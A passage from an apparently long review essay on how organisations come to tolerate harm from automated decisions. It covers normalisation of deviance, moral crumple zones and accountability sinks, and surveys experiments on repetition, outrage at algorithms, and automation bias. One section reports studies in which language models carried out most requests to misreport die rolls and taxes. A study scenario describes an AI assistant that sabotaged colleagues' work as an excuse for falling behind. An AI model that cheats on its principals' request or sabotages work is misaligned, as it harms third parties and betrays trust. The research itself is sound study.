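The two cases also involve different mistakes. NASA misjudged a risk because its staff believed that the seals would hold. Staff who know that 100 people get wrong bills every month know that the harm is already happening, so to accept it they would have to change their minds about whether it matters. The O-ring case is much less useful for explaining that kind of change. It better explains how staff who see early signs of error could persuade themselves that few people are affected.

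Vaughan's theory also applies only where there is a standard to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues observe that a new technology often has no mature standard, so common practice becomes the baseline. An office that never set a maximum error rate can do great harm without deviance in Vaughan's sense.

Externalities cannot be the whole explanation, however, because organisations also ignore dangers to themselves. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after its engineers had over many years come to see strikes by falling insulation foam as normal. Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the Columbia investigation, found the same organisational causes as in the loss of Challenger. After Challenger, NASA had created a new safety office at headquarters but did not give it the direct authority that the commission had recommended. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff and shifted more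 of their work to contractors. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from finance. When an internal test showed that rising interest rates could endanger Silicon Valley Bank, its risk department changed the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

Several writers have applied Vaughan's theory to AI. In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes on his software blog, Johann Rehberger argues that companies are learning to trust the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots, even though these models don't follow instructions reliably. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax or skip human oversight "because 'it worked last time.'" He argues that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. This is plausible, but the quoted passages give no count of companies that have reduced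 oversight, and a company might reasonably reduce it because the software has improved.

Barkett and colleagues make a similar argument about the companies that develop AI, but admit that their evidence is consistent with normalisation and doesn't prove it. Revisions to a company's safety policy, for instance, might reflect either falling standards or sensible learning. To tell these apart, they suggest checking whether revisions follow new information about safety, which would indicate learning, or moves by competitors, which would indicate normalisation. A similar test would work for the benefits office, which is probably learning if it relaxes its checks after an audit finds fewer errors, but probably not if it does so because it has missed its recovery target.

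### How responsibility spreads

A penalty deters an organisation only if somebody can establish who should pay it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can instead fall on a worker with little control over an automated system. In Elish's account, the worker nearest the machine takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

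One of her examples is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A preliminary federal report found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and that Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Yet soon after the crash the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide. She had been looking down shortly before the impact, so there was some basis for blaming her, but she was one part of a system that other people had designed.

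Elish does not claim that every automated system has a crumple zone. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Investigators traced the problem to software, and blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Wrong bills and wrongful refusals also tend to emerge slowly, so they may resemble the Therac-25 more than the Uber crash.

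Human review could still create a crumple zone, where a worker takes the blame for an automated system's mistake. Kroll and colleagues describe a nurse who is blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), the people who answer for an organisation's decisions need both room for discretion and something to lose, and workers in a crumple zone lack the discretion. A clerk who has ten seconds to confirm each bill is in that position. Experiments can test how people behave when they review automated recommendations.

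Organisations can also be structured so that nobody is blamed for a harm. The economist Dan Davies calls such a structure an "accountability sink". Working Library's *Unaccountability machine*, a blog post about his book, quotes his condition that a sink must stop affected people's reactions from influencing the system. In the post's example, a hotel company executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts, and a guest arrives to find her room unready. The desk clerk can offer her a voucher, but she has no way to reach the executive. Davies also holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it, and on that view the clerk is hardly accountable.

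Accountability sinks can arise without bad intentions. *Accountability Sinks*, a post on the blog 250bpm, gives the example of a couple who stop quarrelling about the dishes by taking alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up because it isn't the other's turn. The rota solved a real problem, just as fixed rules can protect claimants from a clerk's prejudices, but it had no procedure for exceptions.

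Contracts with outside firms spread responsibility further. Suppose a vendor supplies the insurer's software in return for a tenth of the money the software saves. The vendor earns $100 from a wrongful refusal, but its contract states that the insurer makes every final decision. The insurer tells customers that it relies on specialist software, and the employee who confirmed the refusal says that she followed the recommendation. Each statement may be true. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that authorities might struggle to fine organisations for harmful automated decisions, and that fines and criminal penalties would then encourage less caution. If a court can hold someone liable for only one in four of the insurer's proven wrongful refusals, the necessary penalty rises from $18,800 to $75,200.

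Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try. They reviewed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and identified 20 conditions that can produce this result. One condition, found only in the interviews, was that some practitioners were unaware of accountability standards and had no contact with them. The interviews are evidence of how accountability can fail, but not of how often it does. The claim of impossibility also applies only while the arrangement stays the same, and a law that made the insurer fully liable for its vendor's software would change it.

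### Accidents that nobody accepted

Some disasters happen without anyone having tolerated the harm. In his 1984 theory of "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because their possibility is built into the system, whatever the people who run it think of the harm.

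His classic example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. As Elish recounts, maintenance workers accidentally blocked the water in part of the cooling system. A relief valve then jammed open, and backup pipes failed because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank. Its staff misread the situation and shut off the pumps that could have cooled the reactor.

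The benefits office has neither of Perrow's features. Its wrong bills have a simple cause, and the weeks between a bill and its payment leave plenty of time to correct a mistake. The theory might apply better to a chain of automated systems, such as one where an unpaid wrong bill lowers a claimant's credit score and a landlord's software then rejects her application for a flat.

The distinction matters because an operator can present a preventable harm as an unavoidable accident. Kroll and colleagues argue that people often knew of the dangers behind famous disasters but did not act on them. Three Mile Island supports both their view and Perrow's. Workers there were trying to unclog a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

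### Pressures to correct the harm

The insurer's calculation leaves out its reputation. Customers who learn of a wrongful refusal may leave even if they never appeal. If each departing customer would have brought in $4,700 of future profit, wrongful refusals stop being profitable once a fifth of the wrongly refused customers leave, because the lost profit then averages $940 per wrongly refused customer. The risk of losing customers can be a powerful incentive where they have a choice and can recognise a wrongful refusal. It is much weaker at a benefits office, because claimants cannot go elsewhere.

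Professional norms can lead staff to object even when the harm is profitable. The Morton Thiokol engineers did so the night before Challenger's launch, and managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues study Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and in all three, people raised concerns through the proper channels without success. These failures are weak evidence of how often norms work, because a launch that managers postpone after an engineer's warning leaves no disaster to study.

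Research on "high-reliability organisations" looks at success instead. Kroll and colleagues report that some organisations maintain strong safety records even with unreliable equipment. These organisations investigate small irregularities, have staff check one another's work, and respond to failures by improving the system before looking for someone to blame. Commercial aviation is encouraging because it is both safe and extensively automated, and Elish acknowledges that automated systems have made flying significantly safer overall.

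These practices are hard to copy selectively. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing someone to argue against the group had limited effects when the dissent was not genuine, and they argue that critics need protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Aviation also has the advantage that a plane crash is impossible to overlook. The benefits office would have to look for people it had wrongly billed to get comparable information.

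Software may make that search easier. A clerk who refuses an application may not fully know her own reasons, and an investigator cannot have her decide the same case afresh. But the investigator can run a program twice on the same file, changing only the applicant's postcode, and compare the results. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* that algorithms require far more specificity than human decision-making usually allows, which can help people detect discrimination. They also accept that algorithms, as organisations use them today, can increase the risk of discrimination.

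The argument also applies to other errors. The benefits office could rerun a month's bills against corrected payroll records and find all 100 people who owed nothing. If a regulator rechecked the insurer's refusals in the same way and made it repay every wrongly refused customer on the same terms as a successful appeal, the insurer would lose an average of $200 per wrongful refusal instead of gaining $940, without any extra penalty.

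The operator usually holds the records, and the people it has harmed may not be able to get them. Nguyen and colleagues find that commercial secrecy can make systems more opaque. Language models can be harder to examine because they may give different answers to the same file, although an investigator can repeat the test many times and count the results. Human decisions can also be tested statistically, and *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting unjustified differences between groups in both human and automated decisions.

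Software has the greatest advantage when an investigator needs to prove an error in an individual case and has access to the program, the original data and the correct records. An operator with the same access has little excuse for not knowing about the errors.

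## Experiments on how people judge repeated and machine-made harms

NASA's engineers took years to start seeing damaged seals as normal, and researchers can't repeat those years to find out what changed their minds. Psychologists instead test a much smaller version of the process by describing a wrong to volunteers and asking how bad it was. They vary how often each volunteer reads about the wrong, or whether a person or a machine committed it.

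### Repeated wrongs and common wrongs

People judge a wrong slightly less harshly when they have read about it before. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, found this in seven experiments with 3,301 participants. The effect held for sharing fake news, business misconduct and everyday misdeeds. Participants also thought the wrongs they had already read about deserved less punishment.

Effron argues that a repeated wrong seems less bad because anger fades. The fifth report of a company selling dangerous headphones provokes much less anger than the first, and people use the strength of their feeling to judge how bad the act was. Two of his results support this. Descriptions that participants had already read aroused weaker negative feelings, and the effect disappeared when he told participants to judge by reason instead of emotion. If that carries over to organisations, an auditor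 who compares each bill with a written standard should be less prone to the effect than a clerk who goes by how bad a case feels.

In the earlier laboratory experiments, participants reread a description within minutes. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether the effect also occurs in daily life. For 15 days they texted American adults five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. They paid participants a few cents to reply with how interesting each headline was, which gave them a reason to read it. On day 16, 607 participants rated how unethical the behaviour in 16 headlines was, from 0 to 100. Half were new, and participants had already received the others between one and 15 times.

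Participants rated the new wrongs 80.85 on average and the repeated ones 79.40. The standardised effect (the average gap divided by how much the gap varies) was 0.12, about half of what Effron had found in the laboratory with similar headlines. Participants were also less angry about the repeated wrongs, and roughly two-thirds of the gap was statistically associated with that drop in anger. This does not prove that fading anger caused the milder ratings, but it is consistent with Effron's result when participants were instructed to use reason.

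Each further reading had less effect than the one before. In the model that Pillai and colleagues fitted to their data,

fall in rating = 0.8 × ln(number of readings),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Reading a headline 16 times instead of once lowers its rating by about 2.2 points. If the same curve held far beyond the range they tested, a clerk who had seen 1,000 identical wrong bills would rate them only about 5.5 points lower than a newcomer would. A wrong that started at 81 would still score about 75, which is nowhere near acceptance. A real clerk also has pressures that a survey volunteer lacks, such as a monthly target and colleagues who shrug, so the curve may understate how far her judgement would move. But repetition alone seems too weak to turn a serious wrong into an acceptable one.

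Repetition also made the headlines more believable. Participants rated the repeated ones 51 out of 100 for truth and the new ones 47, although all 16 were false. People who repeatedly hear about wrong bills may therefore become slightly more confident that these errors happen, but slightly less bothered by each one.

Frequent reports can also make a wrong seem common, and people tend to judge common behaviour more leniently. Lindström and colleagues (2018) called this the "common is moral" heuristic. Their participants judged both selfish and generous behaviour as more moral when common than when rare. The heuristic explains only a small part of the repetition effect. Effron found mixed support for it, and Pillai and colleagues linked about a sixth of the effect they measured to the repeated wrongs seeming less unusual. It could matter more outside the laboratory, because an error actually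 becomes more common when ten benefits offices install the same faulty program.

The same sensitivity to frequency can raise standards when a harm becomes rarer. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) asked participants to judge a long series of research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants judged more of the ambiguous ones unethical. If the benefits office cut its wrong bills from 100 a month to 25, claimants and staff might start objecting to smaller faults, such as a confusing letter. Complaints could then stay level while the office improved. People's standards may therefore loosen or tighten depending on whether automation makes errors more or less common.

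### Discrimination by software and by a person

People may also judge a harm differently because a machine did it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies on gender discrimination in hiring, inspired by a recruitment program that Amazon built and then scrapped. In a typical study, participants read about a technology company that hires almost no women because its initial screening rates women lower than men. Some read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and the others that an algorithm did.

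In the second study, which analysed responses from 770 Americans, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist was responsible and 61 when the algorithm was. The standardised gap, measured against the spread of people's ratings, was 0.42. Bigman and colleagues call this the "algorithmic outrage deficit" and attribute it to perceived motives. Participants were much more inclined to believe that the specialist disliked women or didn't want to hire them, and once the analysis accounted for that belief, no significant gap in outrage remained.

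The difference in outrage narrowly missed significance among this study's first 240 participants, so the researchers recruited more, which made a false positive more likely. However, they publicly registered the addition, the result remained significant after a statistical correction, and five further studies found a gap in the same direction, including for race and age discrimination. The standardised gap in those five ranged from 0.80 in a sample of 122 people to 0.26 in a roughly representative British sample of 1,503. The British figure is probably the best guide to the size of the effect among the general public.

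If people are less outraged by a machine's discrimination because they see no prejudice in it, evidence that its makers were prejudiced should increase their outrage. Bigman and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that the algorithm was written by a firm known for hostility to women, and others that it was written by a firm that was run by women and paid both sexes equally. Participants rated the same discriminatory behaviour on seven-point scales.

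| Who rated the applicants | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from the sexist firm | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from the egalitarian firm | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When the algorithm's programmers were described as sexist, participants were as outraged as when a human made the decision. The rejected women were equally badly off in each version, so participants were responding to the programmers' character as well as to the harm. This could protect operators from outrage when their software does damage without any ill will, as is usual with collateral harm such as an error in a payroll match.

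Participants who read that the algorithm was humanlike, forming its own tastes and opinions, saw more prejudice in it but were no more outraged overall. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people also trust and forgive a humanlike machine more, which would cancel the effect of the perceived prejudice.

Workers at Norwegian technology companies were less outraged at an algorithm than at a human, and in this sample of 155, the difference was larger among those who said they knew more about AI. This suggests that expert staff may not be the first to object, although the workers rated their own knowledge.

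### Less outrage and the company's responsibility

Experiments give mixed results on whether people blame a company less for discrimination when an algorithm makes its decisions. In one study by Bigman and colleagues, before participants heard about any discrimination, their anger averaged 24 out of 100 toward a company that screened applicants with an algorithm and 11 toward one that used a specialist. After they learned that women had lost out, the averages rose to 65 and 60, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The discrimination added less anger toward the company with the algorithm, but participants had already been angrier at it. In another study, participants who compared two discriminating companies side by side judged the one with the algorithm somewhat less harshly.

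The gap was larger for legal liability. Among 225 men in the United States and Canada, agreement that the company was liable averaged 67 out of 100 when a specialist had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had. But the question concerned a lawsuit for intentional discrimination, and the researchers had told participants that such a case requires proof of intentional prejudice. Participants who saw no prejudice in an algorithm and gave the company a lower liability rating may have been applying the rule correctly. The result is a reason to worry about laws that depend on intent, but it is weak evidence that people would excuse the company under a law based only on outcomes.

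People who are less outraged may still want the system changed. The Norwegian study came closest to measuring this. Workers said whether the company should apologise, audit itself and try to hire more women, and whether it should get rid of the specialist or the algorithm. They were less angry at the algorithm than at the specialist, but their answers to these questions did not differ significantly between the two versions. The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference.

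People at risk of a harm may also react differently from bystanders. In the large British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. The gap among women was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. Bigman and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

### Findings that people judge machines as harshly or more harshly

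Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no leniency towards machines. Their three studies, with 628 participants, described a human and a machine acting independently in situations that ended badly, in settings such as driving, medicine and military operations. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and breaking a norm increased blame about as much for a machine as for a human. The results may differ from those of the hiring studies because whether a low rating counts as sexism depends partly on why someone gave it, whereas running a red light breaks a rule whatever the reason.

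Meier and colleagues also found that blaming one party more led participants to blame the other less. This fits the concern about moral crumple zones, where a worker takes the blame for an automated system's failure. But the trade-off worked in both directions, so people could also blame the worker less when the machine was visibly faulty.

A much wider review, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people judge machines more leniently. It combined studies in which people dealt with either an artificial agent or a human who performed equally well. Across 12 studies, people assigned the artificial agent less responsibility for what happened, with a standardised gap of 0.51. The gap was 0.63 in the nine studies that asked people online to imagine an interaction, but only 0.19, and not statistically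 significant, in the three that put people into a real one in a laboratory. Three studies are too few to show that the gap disappears in real encounters, but all the hiring experiments used imagined cases, so they may overstate how forgiving people would be in practice.

Experiments differ on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes a study by Hong in which 248 participants read about car accidents and blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver. It also describes a study by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 participants blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation when a risky decision caused harm. People may resent machines' driving mistakes more because they expect machines to drive better than humans. When the harm comes from a judgement call, they may look for a responsible person instead. Neither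 explanation covers every result, and the safest conclusion is that no general rule about blaming machines fits the evidence.

In their own experiments, Manoli and colleagues tested how one machine's misconduct affects the reputation of others. Participants read about an office assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and harmed its colleagues' work. They became more suspicious of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but did not think worse of humans in general when it was a human. This is partly because "humans in general" includes the participants and the people they love, which makes the comparison a little unfair to AI. A fairer comparison, between chatbot assistants and human personal assistants as groups, found no significant difference in how far suspicion spread.

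Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments, summarised by Manoli and colleagues, that are more relevant to automated decisions. More than 3,000 participants read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure damaged people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's failure damaged their opinion of other humans. This works against normalisation, because a scandal at one benefits office could make people less tolerant of automated decisions at every other office. This reaction could also be unfair to an office whose software works well.

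### Unfavourable decisions about oneself

Most of these participants were judging harm to strangers. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, studied reactions to decisions about the participants themselves. In one scenario, business students imagined being an intern in a workplace dispute that a manager or an AI would settle. Across six experiments with 2,794 people, participants saw an unfavourable decision as fairer, and reacted less negatively to it, when it came from an AI. They thought of the AI as unemotional, so they were less inclined to suspect a grudge.

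This finding is more troubling than the outrage deficit, because many safeguards depend on affected people objecting. Suppose customers of the hypothetical insurer trust its software a little more than they would trust a clerk, and the share of wrongly refused customers who appeal drops from 5 per cent to 4. The penalty needed to remove the insurer's gain then rises from $18,800 to $23,800 per proven case. The experiments did not measure appeals against a real insurer, and a customer who urgently needs treatment has far more reason to object than a student reading a scenario. An unfavourable decision may also be correct, in which case people lose nothing by accepting it calmly.

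The extra trust in AI also weakened when Choi and Chao reminded participants that AI can be biased, and the difference in perceived fairness between AI and human decisions shrank. Operators that have to tell people how their systems can go wrong may therefore receive more of the objections they need to hear.

### Choosing between accuracy and fairness

In *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when an operator knowingly chooses a harm to meet its target, which is closer to the claim than an error discovered by an audit. British participants read about a company that could choose between two settings for its hiring software. One was very accurate but favoured men over equally skilled women, and the other was less accurate but treated them equally. A second experiment applied the same choice to dismissals.

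Participants felt more anger and contempt towards the company when it chose accuracy. In the hiring experiment, the average on a seven-point scale was 2.58, against 1.74 when it chose equal treatment. The dismissal experiment gave a similar result, and in both experiments participants who condemned the company more were also more inclined to speak badly of it. So people object when a company knowingly puts performance before fairness, but their average reaction to open sex discrimination was mild.

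Praise for the fairer choice depended on how many skilled hires the company gave up to make it. In a third experiment, participants admired the company for choosing fairness when nine in ten of its hires would have the right skills. When only six in ten would, the extra admiration was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The company that chose the biased software drew more condemnation in both cases.

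Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, asked each of 1,975 Americans to choose between two algorithms in 12 cases from lending, insurance and healthcare. One algorithm ignored group membership and was more accurate overall, but made more errors about a disadvantaged group. The other was less accurate overall but affected the groups equally. Participants chose the equal-impact algorithm 65 per cent of the time when it was 5 percentage points less accurate, and 39 per cent of the time when it was 20 points less accurate. They also chose it more often when the disparity between groups was larger.

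Percentages like these can be hard to picture, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 594 people and concrete numbers. In one version, the more accurate algorithm wrongly refused loans to 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the alternative wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in each group. With this gap of 20 percentage points, 73 per cent of people preferred the alternative, averaged over different losses of accuracy. When the gap was only 4 points, 29 per cent did. Most people were willing to tolerate a small disparity as a side harm, but they did so as soon as they heard of it, so their tolerance was not a result of normalisation.

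The first experiment also included a small test of whether existing practice makes a harm seem normal. Some cases stated that the company already used the algorithm with unequal effects, and others that it used neither algorithm. If people defer to existing practice, support for the equal-impact alternative should have been lower when the unequal algorithm was already in use. It fell from 53 to 52 per cent, which was not a significant change. Reading that a company uses an algorithm is very different from living with one for ten years, but the test provided no evidence that existing use alone makes people more accepting.

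Political differences were far larger. In the first experiment, Democrats had a 66 per cent probability of choosing the equal-impact algorithm and Republicans 33 per cent. Averages across all participants can therefore hide a disagreement between two groups about whether a disparity is a problem.

### An experiment on repeated automated harm

The most important test of the claim would expose people repeatedly to harms from automated decisions and measure whether their objections faded. None of these experiments set out to do this. The hiring experiments compared machines with people but did not repeat the wrongs, and Pillai and colleagues, who did repeat them, made no such comparison. Adding the two effects together would be a guess. Someone who never suspected software of malice has less anger to lose, so repetition might change reactions to automated harms less than reactions to human ones.

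The text-message method could test this directly. Researchers could send people reports of wrongful benefit bills for several weeks, attribute half of the bills to software and half to clerks, and then ask whether the office should change its procedures. They would need a large sample. The study with 607 people could reliably detect an effect of about 1.4 points, and detecting a difference half that size would take at least four times as many people.

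Existing data may allow a rougher test. Mourali and colleagues had participants judge 12 algorithms in a row and published the data. The main analysis pools the 12 choices, but comparing each person's early and later choices could show whether tolerance of the disparities grew. Participants typically took only 16 minutes, so finding no change would be weak evidence that tolerance doesn't grow over longer periods.

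## Experiments on people and AI agents given a target

Managers at the hypothetical benefits office gain from wrong bills, an incentive missing from experiments in which people only read about a biased hiring program. Some researchers reproduce that incentive by paying volunteers according to a number they can inflate by cheating. Others give an AI program a set of rules and a target that is hard to meet without breaking them, and record what the program does.

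### Cheating through a machine

People cheat more when a machine does it for them, and the size of the increase depends on how they instruct it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed American participants ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, for which an honest report earned 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents.

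The first study divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls without a machine. Another wrote rules for which number a machine should report for each possible roll. A third picked a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, which could be honest, partly inflated or all sixes. The last group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| Who reported the rolls | Participants who chose honesty |
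|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following the participant's rules | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | about 50% |
| A machine given a goal | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

To cheat by writing rules, a participant has to tell the machine to lie, for example by reporting a six when the die shows a two. With the dial, she can ask for profit without asking for any false reports, and leave the machine to work out which rolls to misreport. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them cheat without seeing themselves that way.

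Any dial setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, so the 85 per cent who cheated include people who moved it only one notch. The stakes were tiny. But the result is relevant to the benefits office, where a manager might never approve a rule to bill people who owe nothing, yet could get the same bills by telling the software to maximise recovery. Her case is more innocent in one respect, because the office can also recover more money by finding real debts, whereas the die rolls were fixed and extra profit could come only from false reports. The experiment is closer to the case of a manager who already suspects that the extra money comes from people who owe nothing.

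### Whether the agent obeys

Most people told to cheat don't fully comply, even when they are paid to. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a person and one for a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more of it from machines than from people. Köbis and colleagues then gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people, whom they paid to comply.

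People and language models differed most when the instructions asked for full cheating. People complied with roughly 25 to 40 per cent of such requests across the die-roll task and a later tax task. The language models complied with about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. An office that replaces clerks with software may therefore lose a safeguard it didn't know it had, because some clerks would have refused to cheat.

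The tax task is closer to collateral harm, since the cheating hurt a third party. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of what they declared to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and human agents 85.0 per cent, a small but statistically significant gap.

Whether warnings stopped the language models from cheating depended on the model, the wording and the placement. Köbis and colleagues tested a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each in either the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's request. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, usually stopped cheating under all six versions. In the die-roll task, the other three usually kept cheating unless the outright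 ban came at the end of the request. An operator can write such a ban only for misconduct it has foreseen.

Letting people choose not to delegate may also help. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74 per cent of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do it themselves in future.

### Punishment for a machine's mistake

Using a machine may also protect the person responsible when something goes wrong. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten puzzles, then decided whether to rely on her own answers or an agent's. A stranger earned a bonus if one answer, drawn at random from the ten, was correct. The agent was another participant in some sessions and, in others, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The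 stranger could raise or cut the participant's pay by up to €4, depending on whose answers she had chosen and whether the drawn answer was correct.

The strangers gave the participant an average of €1.30 when an algorithm's mistake cost them the bonus, compared with €0.85 when the mistake was her own. With a human agent instead of an algorithm, the averages were €0.83 for the agent's mistake and €0.73 for the participant's own, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the strangers reacted less harshly when the participant had delegated to a machine, which fits the weaker outrage that observers feel at discrimination by software. The evidence is thin, because the result for machines only just reached significance and the researchers tested each gap separately instead of testing whether the gap for machines was larger than the gap for people.

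Participants did not seem to exploit the leniency. They delegated to the algorithm 56 per cent of the time and to another person 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They delegated mainly because they expected to have made many errors themselves. A company that has studied how customers assign blame might behave more strategically than a student who has just learned about the choice.

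### Automation bias and human review

Many laws and company policies rely on human review to catch a machine's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, can make that review much less effective. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which people don't look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. It cites an early flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots shut it down, while only a quarter made the same error with a traditional checklist.

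Professional experience only partly protects people from being misled by automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

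If clerks checking the benefits office's 100 wrong bills were affected as strongly as the inexperienced radiologists, they would catch about 20 instead of 80. But Dratsch and colleagues first showed the radiologists ten correct suggestions to build their trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The effect may be smaller with a different mix of errors or a less credible system.

An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, produced a smaller estimate. In it, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of the proportion of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They adopted advice that contradicted their own estimate 67 times. This improved the result 29 times and worsened it 38 times, so the advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7 per cent of the estimates. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but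 it made the resulting errors larger.

People who distrust an AI may still follow its biased recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI models that favoured particular racial groups. According to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often without AI advice, but followed a biased model's preference up to 90 per cent of the time. Even those who rated the AI as poor or unimportant shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. The largest effects came from the most severe bias.

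Paying people to be accurate does not solve the problem either. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. In their experiment, participants answered reasoning problems with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly programmed to be either right or confidently wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants accepted its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. In a later study described in the same article, participants used a chatbot that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Paying them for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9 to 16 per cent, but people without the chatbot got 27 per cent right.

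In other experiments, people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point military cadets with members of the public on an identification task. In both groups, participants who disagreed with the AI were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. A clerk with that tendency at the benefits office might overrule the software when it correctly cancels a bill.

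Evidence from working professionals is more mixed than the laboratory results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with practising physicians, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who did not. The doctors apparently did not copy the assessments, although this doesn't show how they would respond to a wrong one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their earlier practice. This suggests that exposure doesn't always make people more deferential.

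Some people distrust a machine but follow it because disagreeing is risky. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced their personal and professional risk. They attribute this to the institution's incentives rather than to automation bias. People who comply for this reason don't necessarily accept the harm. A clerk who confirms a wrong bill to protect her job may still think that the office should change its software.

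Human review can be better designed than a "confirm" button. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. The benefits office could make rejecting a bill as quick as approving it. It could also have clerks estimate the debt before they see the software's figure, so that any disagreement is visible. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, explains that researchers can measure automation bias by counting how often a wrong recommendation overturns an initially correct judgement. If the office kept both figures, it could run the same count on its own clerks.

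### AI agents that break rules to reach a target

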